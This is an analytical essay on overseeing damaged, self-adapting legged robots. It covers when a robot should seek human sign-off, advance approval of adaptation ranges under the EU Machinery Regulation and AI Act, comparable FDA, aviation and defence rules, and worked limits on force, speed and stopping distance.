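The result for the trials depends on the corridor being empty. If people might walk in, L could rise to 100,000 and asking would save 1,500, so the robot should ask. Even when the expected loss is low, the robot also needs some evidence that the trials are safe. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the robot has to stop exploring if the evidence supports none of the available trials.

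The decision to keep the gait is the easiest to delay, since little is lost if an engineer tests the gait the next day. A review is therefore worthwhile even when the gait is probably fine.

Returning a damaged robot to work near people requires the most evidence. Improving on its old gait is not enough because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a policy can be better than an unsafe one and still be unsafe. If the damaged robot falls ten times an hour with the old gait and five times with the new one, the search has succeeded, but the robot is still too unsafe to walk through a hospital ward.

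As part of that evidence, the reviewer should receive the record of the whole search, including the falls. Zhou and colleagues want safety evaluations to include rejected trials and recoveries, because averages for the final policy can hide failures that happened during adaptation. A gait that completed all its trials may differ only slightly from one that threw the robot onto its side.

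## Approving a range of adaptation in advance

Before a robot goes to work, people can also approve a range of behaviour within which it may adapt freely. If engineers had already allowed a slower gait for stiff joints, the 200 robots with stiff knees would not have had to queue for approval. People already control a car's emergency braking this way.

An advance approval has to define what the robot may change, how it checks that a change is within the approved range, and what it does if the change is outside it. Usually, the robot will then wait somewhere safe and ask for human sign-off. European machinery law contains parts of such a scheme.

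### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most industrial robots, but not cars, aircraft, military machines or machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. A robot for a nuclear plant is exempt only if complying with the regulation could undermine the plant's nuclear safety.

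Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves. For the categories in Annex I, Part A, they need a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Items 5 and 6 cover safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning, show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and are responsible for "ensuring safety functions". In recital 54, the European Union explains that such systems might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm because they depend on data, are opaque and act autonomously. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers can avoid this assessment by following published standards for machines in Part B, but not for those in Part A.

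Whether items 5 and 6 apply depends largely on the words "ensuring safety functions". Article 3(4) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Choosing a gait is not necessarily such a function. Suppose a robot learns new gaits while a separate filter, with a fixed rule, stops it near people. The filter performs the safety function but doesn't learn, so items 5 and 6 would probably not apply. They probably would if the filter learned the robot's new stopping distance after damage.

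This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the filter fixed after damage, even though updating it can make the robot safer, because a fixed filter avoids the outside assessment. A manufacturer might therefore choose a fixed filter tuned for weak brakes, which makes the intact robot slower.

Robots that balance are harder to classify. Section 1.3.1 of Annex III requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn or fall. A humanoid's walking policy keeps it from falling on someone, so one could argue that the policy itself ensures a safety function, but the regulation doesn't settle this.

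Item 6 of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) requires the notified body, an outside assessor, to assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine. The manufacturer remains responsible for checking how a learned filter works with a new gait.

### What the manufacturer has to foresee

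Part B of Annex III requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A company that sells a hexapod as able to walk on five legs can clearly foresee five-legged gaits, but it may not foresee that a bent leg will sweep across the floor at shin height.

Section 1.2.1 sets requirements for the control system. Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings, even while the machine is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving control system must not cause actions outside the machine's "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep records of safety-related decisions for one year and of safety software versions for five years.

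The ban on dangerous changes to safety settings raises a problem for filters that recalculate their own limits. A robot that detects weak brakes and starts braking earlier becomes safer, but the same software could overestimate the brakes and create a hazard by braking later. A manufacturer might therefore have to let the software tighten limits but never loosen them. The robot would then stay slow after a repair until an engineer reset the limits.

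Section 1.2.1 also requires that a fault in the control system's hardware or logic not lead to a hazardous situation. A failed motor controller probably counts as one, but a snapped leg may not. The general duties on stability and strength still apply to the leg.

Section 1.2.3 of the regulation, on starting, comes closest to requiring sign-off. A person must normally restart a machine after it has stopped, whatever the cause, and initiate any significant change in its operating conditions. In automatic mode, however, the machine may do either by itself if this does not create a hazardous situation. A damaged robot could therefore return to work by itself only if its manufacturer could show that this was safe, and six completed five-second trials of a new gait would be weak evidence of safety.

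### Does a frozen model evolve?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Engineers train most neural networks before sale and then freeze their weights, so it matters whether the term covers all trained systems or only those that keep learning after sale.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading. It says the law is about a system's ability to adapt, and that a frozen network's behavior still emerged from training instead of from written rules. Intertek would therefore include a network that detects anomalies with fixed weights. The company sells assessments of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this reading. In *Machine head*, Murphy (2026), a lawyer at an automation company, also takes the wording to cover AI-based safety systems in general.

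Good textual arguments support the narrow reading. "Self-evolving" naturally describes something that changes by itself, whereas engineers change a network during training. The duty to assess how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve over its life would also have little point if the behaviour stopped evolving before sale.

Recital 55 doesn't resolve the dispute. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, so it may meet the first condition, but it hardly meets the second because nobody programmed its responses. The reasons in recital 54 favour the broad reading because a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning and depends just as much on its training data.

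The narrow reading probably fits the regulation's wording better for a frozen network without memory. But a policy that adapts in context could be covered even on that reading, if it ensures a safety function, because the regulation refers to self-evolving behaviour, not self-evolving weights. LocoFormer, for example, keeps its weights fixed but changes its response to a locked knee within seconds.

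Manufacturers may have to decide without official guidance. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the European Commission had published only a few chapters of its own guide and that the editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding in any case. Existing standards also offer limited help, because the Commission plans to add restrictions to them where they do not cover the new requirements on AI.

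### Can a robot modify itself?

A machine that someone has substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3(16) of the European Union's regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
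3. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

If the manufacturer planned for a robot to choose another gait after losing a leg, the choice is not a substantial modification. An unplanned change might still not meet the third condition. For example, a new gait could make collisions more forceful, but the owner might reduce that risk by keeping people out of the room, without adding a protective device to the robot. The definition would then not require a new assessment, even though the new gait was unplanned and more dangerous.

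It is also unclear whether damage counts as a modification. The definition doesn't require a person to have made the change, but recital 26 and the duties that follow are written as if somebody did. Murphy explains that under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A robot can't take on legal duties, so if an unplanned adaptation met the definition, the text wouldn't settle whether those duties fell on the owner who let the robot run or the company that wrote its software.

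The rule is easier to apply to repairs. An owner who fits a heavier leg and has to add a brace to keep the robot from tipping over may have substantially modified it. Replacing a leg with an identical one is ordinary repair as long as the robot still complies.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with systems that continue to learn. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a high-risk system of this kind is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Many AI safety components are classed as high-risk. The Act was amended in July 2026, and the page still showed the earlier wording of Article 43. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out",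 which is a fair description of what a limping robot does.

The word "pre-determined" could still cause difficulty. A provider can describe a planned change from one gait to another, but an adaptive policy may produce a gait that nobody has described. If the documentation instead allows any gait below a certain speed and force, the provider has determined the range but not each gait within it. The article doesn't make clear whether determining the range is enough.

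According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. For example, a robot that limps to spare one leg collects little data about using that leg normally, so retraining on that data could prolong the limp.

However, most of these articles will not apply directly to robot makers. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, most of the high-risk provisions therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, which is also the new starting date for the Act's own rules on high-risk AI in other regulated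 products. The rules for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027.

The new machinery requirements must reflect the Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43. The Machinery Regulation has its own exemption for changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned, but its definition does not require those changes to be described in the technical documentation. Without that requirement, a company could more easily claim after an accident that it had planned for the robot's new gait.

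The reform's effect will depend on what the Commission writes, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, robot makers will have to work with the Machinery Regulation's existing text.

### Medicine, aviation and defence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. A company that makes a medical device with AI software can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

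A robot maker could borrow this structure, but a damaged robot would have to carry out much of the plan by itself. A device company can test an update on stored patient data before any patient depends on it, while a robot that has just lost a leg may have only a corridor, a few minutes and its own sensors for testing a change.

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about learning during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that have finished learning before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as separate assurance problems. In the 2026 omnibus, the European Union also required the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in several kinds of aviation rules for AI safety components.

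US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as reissued in January 2023, requires an autonomous weapon system to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. Such a rule would prevent an inspection robot from using a newly learned gait during the same mission. The restriction may be reasonable for a weapon, but a robot in a flooded tunnel might be lost while it waited for the tests.

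All these approaches work best when a change produces a new version that someone can test before release. They are less suited to a machine that has to change before it can reach the people who could test it.

### Three robots under the European rules

The difference is clearest for three kinds of robot. This comparison assumes that the adaptive software in each one also performs a safety function, such as keeping a heavy machine from falling on people, because otherwise items 5 and 6 of the Machinery Regulation's list would not apply to any of them.

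| | Chooses from a fixed repertoire | Adapts in context | Updates its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A hexapod with 13,000 stored gaits | A robot with fixed weights and 18 seconds of memory | A robot that retrains its policy every night |
| What engineers can specify before sale | Every gait, though tested mainly on an intact body | The weights, and test results for foreseen faults | The training method and the tests each update must pass |
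| What a log of software versions shows | No new version | No new version | A new version for each update |
| Is its behaviour self-evolving? | Unclear | Probably | Yes |

The hexapod's gaits are fixed, but it uses a Gaussian process to learn which of them still work. One could therefore say either that the robot only selects from an approved list or that its behaviour evolves. The manufacturer can argue strongly that it planned each choice, so none is likely to be a substantial modification. That argument is weaker if damage makes a stored gait move the robot in a way nobody tested.

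For the robot that adapts in context, the record of software versions is of little use to an investigator because it would show the same version before and after the robot began to limp. The separate record of safety-related decisions might reveal the change. But if that record were a list of internal network values, it would comply with the duty to keep data, yet an inspector could not tell from it why the robot fell.

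The robot that retrains at night is the easiest to regulate in advance. Its manufacturer could allow updates that pass 1,000 simulated runs without a fall and keep the previous version in reserve. The robot can stay in its dock until the tests are complete. The law therefore works best for the kind of adaptation that people already have the most time to review.

### Limits on effects instead of causes

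The main objection to approving adaptation in advance is that a plan covers only the damage its writers foresaw, and adaptation is most valuable for damage they didn't foresee. A marked-up draft of the Machinery Regulation from the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) includes a concern about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale, but the final text still relies on what manufacturers can foresee. A plan might allow one gait for a missing leg and another for a dead motor, but be useless for a leg that is bent, slipping and intermittently powered.

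One reply is to limit the effects of the robot's movements instead of listing possible faults. The plan could allow any gait after any fault, as long as the robot stays slow, pushes gently and keeps away from people. Even a hexapod has far more possible combinations of faults than ways to hurt someone, such as hitting, crushing, burning or falling on them. The regulation's "defined task and movement space" is a limit of this kind, because the robot must stay inside it whatever has broken.

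Advance approval works best when the robot is confined by something like a fence. If the robot can't get over or through it, people outside are safe from its movements whether it has lost a leg or has a stiff knee. Limits that depend on the robot's own body are less reliable.

Take a cap on motor torque. A torque of 15 newton-metres at the hip produces a force of

15 / 0.3 = 50 newtons

at the end of a leg 30 cm long. If the leg snaps halfway, the same torque produces 100 newtons at the end of the stump. The robot has obeyed its torque cap while doubling the force on anyone it pushes. Engineers could set the cap for a short stump from the start, but the intact robot might then be too weak to climb stairs.

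A speed limit can also miss the main danger. A 68 kg robot walking at 0.3 m/s has a kinetic energy of about 3 joules. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 40 cm, it releases

68 × 9.8 × 0.4 ≈ 270 joules

which is almost 90 times as much. For a heavy robot with legs, the plan therefore needs a limit on distance from people as well as on speed.

That distance depends on what the damaged robot can still do. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it approaches at 0.3 m/s. The robot needs 2 seconds to lie down safely and can reach 1 metre if it falls. It has to begin lying down when the person is still

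(1.6 + 0.3) × 2 + 1 = 4.8 metres

away. If a weak knee doubles the time it needs, the distance becomes 8.6 metres. A plan that fixed the distance at 5 metres would no longer protect the person, although it never mentioned a cause. Limits on effects spare engineers from predicting the fault, but they still have to know whether the damaged robot can keep to the limits.

After damage, the robot should have to check each limit again, preferably with a measurement that doesn't rely on its old body model.

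| Limit | Check after damage | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Walk no faster than 0.3 m/s | Measure speed from the distance to a wall, not from the number of steps | Stay still |
| Keep at least 5 m from people | Scan the area and time how long it takes to lie down | Stay lying down |
| Push with no more than 50 newtons | Recalculate the torque cap for the leg's remaining length | Keep the leg folded |
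| Walk for no more than ten minutes | Use a timer that the adaptive software can't reset | Stop somewhere safe and ask |

Some of these checks are themselves trials. For example, the robot has to stand up before it can time how long it takes to lie down. It should stand up only where a fall would hurt nobody, and if it can't find such a place, it is outside the approved range. The owner could tighten the limits for a particular site, for instance by banning all walking while a school group is in the building, but should not be able to loosen the limits set by the manufacturer.

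Stopping is not always safe when a safety limit fails. Section 1.2.1 of the European Union's regulation requires protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command, but a humanoid whose safety filter no longer matches its body could fall if it stopped in mid-stride. The engineers would need to prepare a controlled way for it to reach the floor and test that method with likely kinds of damage, so the plan would again have to consider some causes of damage.

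Limits on movement also don't prevent dangers that have other causes. A fall might puncture the battery, which could catch fire an hour later while the robot lies still, well within its limits on speed, force and distance. Engineers can add a limit on battery temperature if they think of this danger, but they can't set limits for effects that nobody has considered or that the robot can't measure.

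Approving a range of adaptation in advance works best for a light, slow robot in a closed area, where a few simple limits can prevent most of the harm it could do. Its owner could reasonably let it try unfamiliar gaits without asking first. A 68 kg robot on a busy walkway needs its strength, balance and stopping ability to stay within its limits, and damage can take away any of them. Its approved range might include only lying down and calling for help.
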